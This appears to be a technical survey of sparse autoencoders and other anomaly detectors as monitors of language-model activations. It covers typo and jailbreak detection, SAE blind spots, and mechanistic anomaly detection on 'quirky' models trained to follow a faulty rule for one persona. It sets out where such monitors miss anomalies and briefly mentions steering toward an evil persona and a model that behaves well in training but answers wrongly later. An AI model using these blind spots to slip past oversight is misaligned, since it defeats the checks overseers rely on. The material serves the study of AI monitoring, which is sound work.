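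They tried this on the instruction-tuned Llama 8B with vectors for three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. At the same level of fluency, the model expressed each persona more strongly with clean-up than without it. In their examples of the evil persona, a push of strength 2 without clean-up and a push of strength 3 with clean-up both gave a fluency of 34 out of 100. When asked for its view of privacy in the digital age, the cleaned-up model described listening to "the screams of despair" of people as they surrender what they hold dear.

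The reconstructor removes some of the damage that steering does to the text but keeps the malice. Web text contains plenty of speeches by villains, so the diffusion model was probably trained on similar activations. A monitor based on its reconstruction error might still detect crude steering, because repairing the damage moves the activation back towards natural ones. Luo and colleagues don't report how far it moves. A model that became malicious through a prompt or further training might not show the same damage, and the reconstructor could then change its activations very little.

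### Unfamiliar images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on vision models, changing the inputs while keeping the network the same. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, they trained SAEs on the features that three image networks compute for ImageNet photographs. They then measured reconstruction error on five other image collections, some close to ImageNet and others far from it, such as images of textures. The error on these collections fell as the SAEs used more active features, and the trend was similar across SAE designs and sizes.

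One of the three networks, a ResNet, was itself trained only on ImageNet. Olson and colleagues found that its features were so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them became trivial. A network like this may discard what is unusual about an image before the reconstructor receives the features, and no later detector can recover that information.

Olson and colleagues regard good reconstruction of unfamiliar images as a strength. They also describe SAE features as useful for out-of-distribution detection, but the scores they report are for classification. On difficult natural photographs, a classifier was 61.8 percent accurate with SAE features from DINOv2 and 58.2 percent accurate with the original features. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, it was less accurate with SAE features (66.3 percent) than with the original ones (75.2 percent). How much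 useful information an SAE loses on unfamiliar images therefore depends on the images.

### Dictionaries of random directions

Low error would be better evidence of familiarity if an SAE could achieve it only by learning what normal activations look like. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that learning is necessary by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. They used activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, and varied how many features were active at once.

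In one version, the decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training. In another, the encoder kept its random starting weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives the explained variance, which is 1 minus the unexplained fraction, for SAEs with about 160 active features.

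| SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 |

The soft-frozen SAEs also did nearly as well as the trained ones when a language model tried to describe their features, and when researchers used the features to edit facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard measures don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

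The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. A decoder direction that has moved as far as allowed from its random start is 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a direction set by training, so training can determine up to 36 percent of its squared length. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it leaves nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. Learning the directions therefore matters, but an SAE that never learned them still explains more than half the variance.

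A short calculation shows why. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. Take any vector of length 1 in that space, pick the 160 of 73,728 random directions that line up with it best, and weight each one by its cosine similarity $c_i$ with the vector. Apart from their shared lean towards the vector, the chosen directions are nearly at right angles to one another. With the best overall scaling, their weighted sum therefore reproduces a share of about

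$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{160} c_i^2$$

of the vector's squared length. For this many directions, $s$ is about 0.69 and the share is about 41 percent. Nothing in the calculation depends on normal data, so an anomaly would get the same 41 percent as an ordinary activation. Real SAEs can do better because activations have structure that training can exploit. A trained encoder might also choose directions badly for unfamiliar inputs, which would raise their error. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare familiar with unfamiliar activations, so their results don't show how large that effect is.

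They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others. Each data point combined about 20 of these features in a space of only 100 dimensions. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, the top-k design, recovered 43 percent. An SAE's dictionary might therefore lack a feature that occurs mainly in rare, harmful activity, and the SAE could still approximate that feature with more common ones.

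### Two directions for two pumps

The pump example shows what limiting the number of active features can and can't achieve. Suppose an SAE has learned one direction for each pump's pressure, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its encoder takes the two pressures from the input and sets any negative one to zero. The table compares a version that keeps only the strongest feature with one that can keep both.

| Point | One active feature | Two active features |
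|---|---|---|
| Normal points | 0 | 0 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0.5625 | 0 |
| F (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| (10, −8.5, 0) | 72.25 | 72.25 |

With one active feature, the SAE can return only one of M's two pressures, and losing the other gives an error of $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. The ideal union of the two pressure axes gives the same errors, which no linear autoencoder can match. If the SAE can use both features, it reconstructs M perfectly. Neither version detects F, which needs only one feature, because sparsity limits how many features an input can combine but not how strong each one can be.

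The basic SAE's training penalty grows with feature strength, but this doesn't help to catch F. For a normal pressure $t$, the SAE minimises $(t-f)^2 + \lambda f$ with a feature strength of $f = t - \lambda/2$, so every normal reading has an error of $\lambda^2/4$. If the encoder subtracts the same amount from a pressure of 10, F has the same error. M has two active features and twice the error, but a little sensor noise could hide this difference when $\lambda$ is small.

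The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* use a function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold. With thresholds of 0.9 for the two pumps, the SAE would switch off both of M's features and return (0, 0, 0), for an error of 1.125. But thresholds of 0.1 would also reconstruct all the normal points, so nothing in training favors 0.9. F passes either threshold, because a threshold sets only a minimum strength. Two pumps running together at a pressure of 1.5 would also go unnoticed.

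A language model's SAE can't be limited to one active feature, because a single token of ordinary text involves many features at once. With 160 active features, the SAE can reconstruct an enormous number of feature combinations, most of which never occurred in its training data. A harmful request that combines familiar subjects in a new way could produce one of these combinations.

### What reconstruction leaves out

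Some monitors use an SAE's features or its reconstruction but not the reconstruction error. These monitors benefit when the SAE reconstructs unusual inputs well, and may fail when it discards information they need.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) measures how well SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. This direction is the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones, and it largely controls whether the model refuses a request. *Gemma Scope*'s SAEs, which were trained on the base model, produced a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. After further training on chatbot conversations, the SAEs reached 0.98. The share of the reconstruction's squared length that was perpendicular to the original direction fell from about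 26 percent to 4 percent.

A common measure of SAE quality barely shows the difference between the base-model and chat-trained SAEs. It puts the language model's loss on a scale from 0, for replacing the activation with zeros, to 1, for leaving it alone. On the model's own answers, the base-model SAEs scored 0.98 to 0.99 and the chat-trained ones 1.00. The scores are this close because replacing an activation with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. At layer 15, the language model's loss was 0.299 without an SAE, 0.321 with the chat-trained SAE and 0.445 with the base-model SAE, so the base-model SAE added nearly seven times as much loss as the chat-trained one.

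Yeo and colleagues' extra training would help a monitor that checks the reconstruction for refusal. It could weaken an error score, because the chat-trained SAE reconstructs some of what the base-model SAE misses on harmful requests, leaving less of it in the error.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information about the input than the activation does. Luo and colleagues found that classifiers performed worse with SAE features than with the original activations, averaged over 113 tasks such as recognising an athlete's sport. On Llama 8B, the average AUROC was 0.94 with the activations and 0.90 with all the SAE's features. On the smaller Llama 1B, it was 0.92 and 0.85. Classifiers that used the diffusion model's internal values did as well as those that used the activations on both models, so learning by reconstruction doesn't always cause this loss.

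Using fewer features could still help a probe generalise, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to fit. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. The probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

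In the discussion below the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that lost nothing and separated every concept perfectly might not give better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. A co-author of the report replied that he would have been happy if the SAE probes had done slightly worse, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the case against SAEs as tools for understanding models, but it matters less to someone choosing a monitor, who needs the probe that works best.

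*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Simpler methods did about as well as SAEs even where SAEs at first seemed to have an advantage, such as in finding misleading patterns in a dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A team with enough labelled examples of harm can avoid this problem by training its probe on the original activations, as Cunningham and colleagues did for Claude.

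## Sparse autoencoders as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

In the tests of SAEs on chat models, low error on new activations counted as a success. Other researchers instead want an SAE that reacts visibly to anything unfamiliar. Participants in AI safety forums have debated whether this can work. One objection is that an SAE learns features only for what its training data contain, so it would lack a feature for an anomaly absent from those data. One reply is that the anomaly might still be detectable, because an SAE that lacks a crucial feature may reconstruct the activation unusually badly. However, a detector that uses only the error doesn't need sparse features, and a dense autoencoder might work as well and be easier to train.

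The SAE may also replace a missing feature with several others, which keeps the error low but activates more features than usual. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) combines both signs, the error and the number of active features, in one score.

### The energy score

Their energy score for an activation $x$ with feature strengths $z_i$ and reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is

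$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The error term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data, so it adds 1 to the score for an activation with the median error.

In the feature term, $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. With natural logarithms, each unit of strength adds 6.9 if the feature was active on one example in 1,000, 2.2 if on one in ten, and nothing if on half of them. A feature that is active more than half the time lowers the score. The term is high when an activation has many active features, strong ones or rare ones. It is a graded version of Johnston and colleagues' count of features that were never active on trusted data.

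### Typos in clean stories

Text that a large language model has certainly never seen is hard to find, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, only on TinyStories. This is a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Each character was a separate token, so a typo could not change how the text was split. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories, then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals.

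The number of different features active over a story rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. When every word had a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30 percent more features than on the clean text.

The energy score also rose, from an average of 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. The increase was less than 8 percent, but the scores of clean stories varied so little that heavy damage was easy to detect. With typos in 80 percent of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average flagged 99.8 percent of the damaged stories and 2.3 percent of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, it flagged 88.6 percent of the damaged stories and 0.2 percent of the clean ones.

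The scores of clean stories overlapped heavily with those of stories that had typos in only 20 percent of their words. The table gives AUROCs for the energy score and two alternatives.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

If the energy scores of clean and mildly damaged stories were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.815 would mean that a threshold flagging 2.3 percent of the clean stories would catch only about 23 percent of the damaged ones. At this level of damage, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated, so a monitor that used both might do better than one that used either alone.

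Individual SAE features depend on the random starting weights, but when Suresh and colleagues retrained the SAEs from different starting points, the energy score gave nearly identical results. Detectors at different layers also flagged largely the same stories as damaged.

Unfamiliar style also raised the score. With the small model's SAE, modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so Shakespeare scored as more abnormal than a children's story with a typo in every other word. For an operator trying to catch misuse, the poetry and Shakespeare would both be false alarms.

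The effect is weaker in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 80 percent of words raised the average energy from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores for text with and without typos overlapped more than they did for the small model. Llama's training data probably included many typos from the web, which would make them less unfamiliar.

### How much the error contributes

Suresh and colleagues report that reconstruction error rises on unfamiliar text, but they don't report how well the error term or the feature term detects such text by itself. Going by the formula, the feature term probably makes up nearly all of the score. If the error and its median are in the same units, the error term is about 1 for a typical activation, while the average score on clean stories is 527.9.

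The same is probably true of the 40.8 points that typos add when they affect half the words. For the error term to account for them, the average error would have to rise by about 40 times the median. If an SAE normally leaves 10 percent of the variance unexplained, returning the mean activation every time would raise its average error only tenfold. The researchers intended the scaling to make the two terms comparable, but the reported averages suggest that it doesn't. The typo results are therefore good evidence for code scores but provide little evidence about whether an error score would have worked.

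### Jailbreaks that succeed and jailbreaks that fail

The same team looked for excess features in jailbreaks. They gave 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, to Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model judged that Llama complied with 4,571 of them and refused 5,367. The team then ran an SAE with 65,536 features on the layer 19 activation at each prompt's last token, just before Llama starts to answer.

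From these features they picked the 100 whose activity correlated most with success. The average successful jailbreak activated 10.2 of them and the average failed one 5.3. Some gap is inevitable, because the researchers chose the features for being more active in successful jailbreaks. By a rough calculation, if 65,536 independent features had no real connection with success, and the chosen ones were active about as often as these were, picking the best 100 would still produce a gap of nearly two features in a sample of this size. The actual gap is 4.9, so chance probably explains only part of it. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, and that comparison involves no selection.

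The count of extra features was a mediocre detector. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, flagged 67.4 percent of successful jailbreaks and 32 percent of failed ones.

Both groups consist of jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether jailbreaks look unusual next to ordinary requests, which someone building a monitor would need to know. The researchers say they wanted to understand how jailbreaks get past a model's defences, and they describe the extra features as spurious concepts that distract the model from refusing. But the model may already be preparing its answer by the last token of the prompt. Some of the 100 features could represent the story or instructions it is about to write, which would make them a sign of compliance rather than unfamiliarity.

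A follow-up experiment doesn't settle this. The researchers fine-tuned the earlier layers so that successful jailbreaks would produce feature strengths close to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 percent, with almost no loss on a general knowledge exam and no increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. This shows that the features, or something that changes with them, affect the model's behaviour. However, the model is typically about to refuse when a jailbreak fails, so the training may have worked by strengthening refusal. Yeo and colleagues found that SAE features capture much of the direction that controls refusal.

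### A free number of active features

Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strength. Such an SAE can activate as many features as an input seems to need, so the number of active features can help identify unfamiliar inputs. A top-k SAE always keeps $k$ features, so this number is the same for a clean story and a garbled one. The feature term could still change if the garbled story activated rarer or stronger features, but the feature count, which is the most direct sign of a problem, would no longer be useful.

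If the SAE uses a fixed number of features, some of that sign may appear in the reconstruction error instead, as it did for M when the pump SAE could use only one feature. An engineer who reuses an existing SAE therefore needs to check how it was trained before choosing a score.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, prefer top-k SAEs for detection. They worry that an SAE trained with a penalty may respond to an unfamiliar image with many weak activations, which would blur the difference between normal and abnormal codes. The energy score counts much the same activations. The two approaches disagree because they use different measurements. Oh and colleagues compare the pattern of strengths across features, and fixing the number of active features keeps the extra weak activations out of that pattern.

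### Detection without the decoder

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SAID, that also uses top-k SAEs but does not use reconstruction to score inputs. The researchers start from an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They train an SAE on each of several layers, discard the decoders, and store the average code of the training images for each class and layer. The classifier then assigns each new image a class, and SAID computes the cosine similarity between the image's code and that class's average code at each layer. It averages these similarities over the layers and flags images with low values. Unlike the energy score, SAID needs class labels, both to train the classifier and to compute the average codes.

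On a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 over eight sets of unfamiliar images. The best of seven other detectors, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, had 0.894. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, SAID had 0.896 and the runner-up had 0.893. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, SAID missed 30.5 percent of anomalies on ResNet-50, and the runner-up missed 29.3 percent.

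The averages combine sets with very different results. The table shows results for the vision transformer, with the threshold again set to accept 95 percent of normal images. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain classes that resemble those in ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | SAID, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | Anomalies SAID missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 0.726 | 83.8% |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 0.872 | 47.8% |
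| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.964 | 0.972 | 15.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 0.929 | 0.924 | 26.9% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 20.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 3.5% |
| Clothing | 0.982 | 0.950 | 6.2% |
| COVID-19 scans | 0.981 | 0.961 | 7.7% |

SAID gains most on digits, clothing, scans and textures, which look very different from ordinary ImageNet photographs. It only matches the best competing method on the near-miss classes, and it fails to flag more than four fifths of SSB-Hard. With ResNet-50, its AUROC on SSB-Hard was 0.643, compared with 0.725 for the best competing method.

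Some of SAID's lead probably comes from using several layers. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, which many detectors ignore. Adding intermediate layers improved SAID on every dataset, but it improved a nearest-neighbour detector more. SAID needs less storage than nearest neighbours because it keeps one average code per class and layer. Its codes are not especially sparse, as detection kept improving until about 448 of their 2,048 features were active at once.

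Oh and colleagues used only the last layer of the same type of vision transformer. Their method's average AUROC was 0.873, just below the best rival's 0.876. But at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, it missed 41.0 percent of anomalies, while the next best method missed 43.4 percent. Anomalies from classes similar to the normal ones were again much harder to detect (AUROC 0.790) than those from distant classes (0.928).

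Their analysis helps explain why. When the classifier mistakes a photograph of a wild plant for a plant pot, the image activates many of the main plant-pot features rather than a random set, but more weakly and less sharply than a real plant pot does. This difference is smaller, and so harder to detect, when the unfamiliar class is closer to a known one.

### Different scores, different blind spots

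The pump example shows that code scores also miss some anomalies. The SAE here has one feature per pump and no limit on how many can be active. With two pumps, each feature is active on half the normal readings, so the energy score gives both a weight of zero. If the machine instead has five pumps that take equal turns, each feature is active on a fifth of the readings and has a weight of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The three extra pumps read 0 in every row below. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the code and the average code for the running pump.

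| Point | Squared error | Active features | Feature term | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal points | 0 | 1 | 1.39 to 2.77 | 1 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.08 | 0.71 |
| F (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 13.86 | 1 |
| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 1 | 2.08 | 1 |

No column separates all three anomalies from the normal data. The feature term detects F, which every linear autoencoder with a two-number code missed. But it misses M because it sums the strengths, and two pumps at 0.75 have the same total as one pump at 1.5. The plain count and the cosine similarity detect M but miss F, since neither depends on how strong a single feature is. Only the error detects L, because L's code is ordinary.

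The full energy score would catch F and L if a little sensor noise kept the median error above zero. Combining it with SAID's cosine similarity would catch all three. An input for which the SAE has no feature may affect only the error, which is a reason to keep the decoder even if most of the signal is in the code.

### Text from outside a domain

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a detector meant to keep a specialised language-model assistant from answering requests outside its field. The detector uses SAE features but not reconstruction errors. It averages each feature over the tokens of a text, drops features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It uses the features' strengths only to make this selection. From normal text, it learns how often each feature at one layer occurs with each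 feature at the next. It then flags texts whose feature pairs are improbable.

An early version of the detector that only checked whether features had occurred in normal text had an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of features from adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, and checking triples gave no further gain. A detector that checks pairs can detect some unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, which is the kind of anomaly that M represents.

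The SAE detector, applied to the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.985 when newsgroup posts were the normal data and film reviews or other distant texts were the anomalies. A method that compares a text's likelihood under the base model and under a copy fine-tuned on normal text scored higher, at about 0.998. The SAE detector did better when news articles on one topic were normal and those on other topics were anomalies, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 against 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood method.

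It did much worse on CLINC150, the virtual assistant requests that Barkley and colleagues also used, with an AUROC of 0.739 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.836 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Barkley and colleagues got 0.856 from a plain Mahalanobis distance on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, though the two tests may differ in other ways. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the lower scores to features too coarse to distinguish requests within the assistant's 150 permitted purposes from similar ones outside them.

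Some of its other mistakes are more understandable. A detector trained on business news accepted technology articles about Intel's profits and a computer maker's quarterly loss. These articles are anomalies according to the dataset's labels, but a reader might well call them business news.

### Harm in ordinary language

Typos, digits and film reviews all differ from the normal data on the surface, but a harmful request may not. CLINC150 and SSB-Hard are closer to that situation, and the SAE detectors perform poorly on both.

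Tests with labeled data show whether SAE codes contain the relevant information. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compared probes trained on SAE features with linear probes trained on the original activations.

| Model | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

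The SAE features did worse than the activations on every model, and on Llama 3.1 8B they did no better than guessing. Wider SAEs and nonlinear classifiers didn't close the gap. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a smaller gap for malicious prompts from datasets left out of training, with AUROCs of 0.912 for activations and 0.838 for SAE features.

Rahman attributes the loss to the training objective, which rewards an SAE for preserving the directions along which activations vary most. Activations may vary little along the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts. One such direction accounted for 13 percent of the safety-related variance in the reconstructions and 58 percent of that in the reconstruction errors.

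The missing information ends up in the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, but an error score keeps only the squared length of that difference. If ordinary activations have squared errors in the hundreds, a harmful prompt that shifts the difference by 3 in a new direction adds only 9, which normal variation would easily hide. A probe trained on the difference could detect that direction, but it would need labelled examples of harm. Rahman recommends training the probe on the activation itself and using the SAE only to explain prompts the probe flags. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and for 98 percent of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active SAE features was related to safety.

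## Anomaly detection inside language models with hidden quirks

A supervised probe can catch harm in ordinary language, but only the kinds of harm that someone has labelled. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid the need for labels by examining how the model arrives at its answer. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method looks for outliers in how a model processes an input, because a model may process an ordinary question abnormally or an odd one in the usual way. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

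Christiano describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. In every trusted example, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the predicted picture is the same, but the reason for it has changed. ARC hoped to find an explanation for the model's normal predictions and then test whether that explanation also covers a new prediction. The same test might catch a model that behaves well during training and gives deliberately wrong answers later.

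ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, so experimenters use a cruder substitute. They learn what a model's internals look like on trusted examples and flag answers for which the internals look different.

### Alice, Bob and 32 names

Testing an anomaly detector requires a model that reliably answers in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on questions with two possible answers, so that they answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob.

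Bob's rules resemble mistakes that a person might make. When he adds two numbers, he increases the first digit of the true sum by one, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. He decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere from its longitude. He considers a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. These rules happen to give the right answer on many questions.

The detector trains only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. It must then distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's. This setup imitates a supervisor who can check easy answers but not hard ones. It also tests for false alarms, because Alice's hard questions are new to the detector but harmless.

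Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, combined the probes' outputs, and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 over 11 tasks, depending on the type of probe.

A detector could get such scores just by reacting to unfamiliar names, so Johnston and colleagues gave each role 16 names. They fine-tuned the language model on all 32, but fitted the detector on only four of the Alice-like names and tested it on the other 12 and 12 Bob-like ones. In its first update on the project, the research group EleutherAI reports that the original probe method did significantly worse with the extra names. After trying many alternatives on the model Mistral 7B, the group reached an average of 0.87 with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. This average isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones,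 which covered more models and a slightly different set of tasks.

The extra names don't completely solve the problem. Since the language model has learned which names belong to which role, a detector might detect the role rather than the faulty reasoning. Mistral never learned to answer modular addition questions differently for the two roles, but detectors separated the roles with an average AUROC of 0.878.

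Detectors also did about equally well whether or not Bob's answer differed from Alice's. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when their answers agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. A mechanistic detector should flag a right answer that comes from a faulty rule, but a detector that merely recognised the role would flag it too.

### Arithmetic and everything else

Johnston and colleagues ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable model. The table gives the average and best AUROC among detectors given only trusted examples. Parentheses mark tasks on which the model never learned to treat the two roles differently.

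| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | (0.878) | 0.890 | (0.999) | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
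| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | (0.524) | 0.952 | (0.583) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | (0.529) | 0.957 | (0.558) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | (0.415) | 0.642 | (0.572) |

The best detector was nearly perfect on arithmetic, but detection was inconsistent on everything else. Llama's low scores in parentheses don't count against the detectors, because there was no faulty behaviour to find. The detectors did fail on population and sentiment, where Llama clearly followed Bob's rules, though less consistently than Mistral did. EleutherAI calls these results discouraging in its second update. They show that a model can pick up a faulty behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch.

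The results are weaker evidence that detection gets harder in more capable models. Population and sentiment are the only tasks outside arithmetic that both models learned, and detection was clearly harder on Llama only for population. The published averages exaggerate the difference because they include three tasks that Llama never learned. For example, the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, but Llama's average rises to 0.843 without those three tasks.

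The science questions have a separate flaw. The correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones, so even Alice's hard questions differed greatly from the trusted examples. The population questions were just as unbalanced, but the detectors still worked on Mistral. Plots of Mistral's activations suggest why. In a middle layer, the strongest direction of variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next strongest separated easy questions from hard ones. On sentiment, Alice and Bob were not visibly separated in the same layer.

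Detectors did better when they used the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. One such score, quantum entropy, picks out directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and reached 0.975 on sentiment, where the other detectors had struggled. On Llama, it averaged 0.791 and was still close to guessing on population, at 0.538. Using the whole batch helps because Bob applies the same rule to every question in a task, so his examples are likely to stand out in the same direction. It would help much less against an attack that happens only once.

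### Flows and sparse autoencoders

EleutherAI thought SAE features might separate the two roles more cleanly than raw activations do. It trained a top-k SAE and a normalizing flow on activations from the base version of Llama, before fine-tuning, and tested both.

The flow turns each activation into a vector $z$, and its training pushes the entries of $z$ to behave like independent draws from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under that distribution,

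$$\log p(z) = -\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}$$

so vectors with large entries are improbable. One score flagged outputs with a low density. Another ignored the Laplace distribution and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the flow's outputs on trusted examples.

For the SAE, the researchers counted features that had never been active on trusted examples. This measure is simpler than the energy score, which also uses the features' strengths. The table shows the AUROC on the seven tasks that Llama learned, with scores combined across layers.

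| Task | Distance on activations | Flow density | Distance on flow outputs | Count of new SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.497 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
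| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.454 |

The flow's density was no better than guessing on addition, subtraction and modular addition, even though the distance on the same outputs was almost perfect. The outputs therefore still differed between Alice and Bob, but the density score didn't reflect that difference. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the narrow set of prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow learned, which would make Alice's questions look improbable too. The distance avoids this problem because its mean and covariance come from Alice's trusted examples. A flow trained on the right data could still fail, as flows trained on images have.

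The distance on flow outputs and the count of new SAE features performed almost the same as the distance on raw activations, including on the two tasks where that distance failed. Johnston and colleagues did not use the SAE's reconstruction error as a score, so their experiments don't directly test whether an SAE reconstructs Bob's activations too well.

### The distance between Alice and Bob

The researchers found that a simple measure of separation predicted where detection would work. For a given task, model and layer, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations on Alice's and Bob's test questions, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of both groups together. The separation is

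$$S = \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

which is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those on the science questions. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

An operator can't calculate $S$ in advance because it requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs only the model's outputs, but the best one, the variance of those outputs, explained about a fifth of the variation in $S$.

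Changing the anomaly score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, although one measures distance from a single mean and the other compares local densities. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new SAE features had a correlation of 0.99. The detectors therefore succeeded and failed on the same tasks, though they may not have flagged the same questions.

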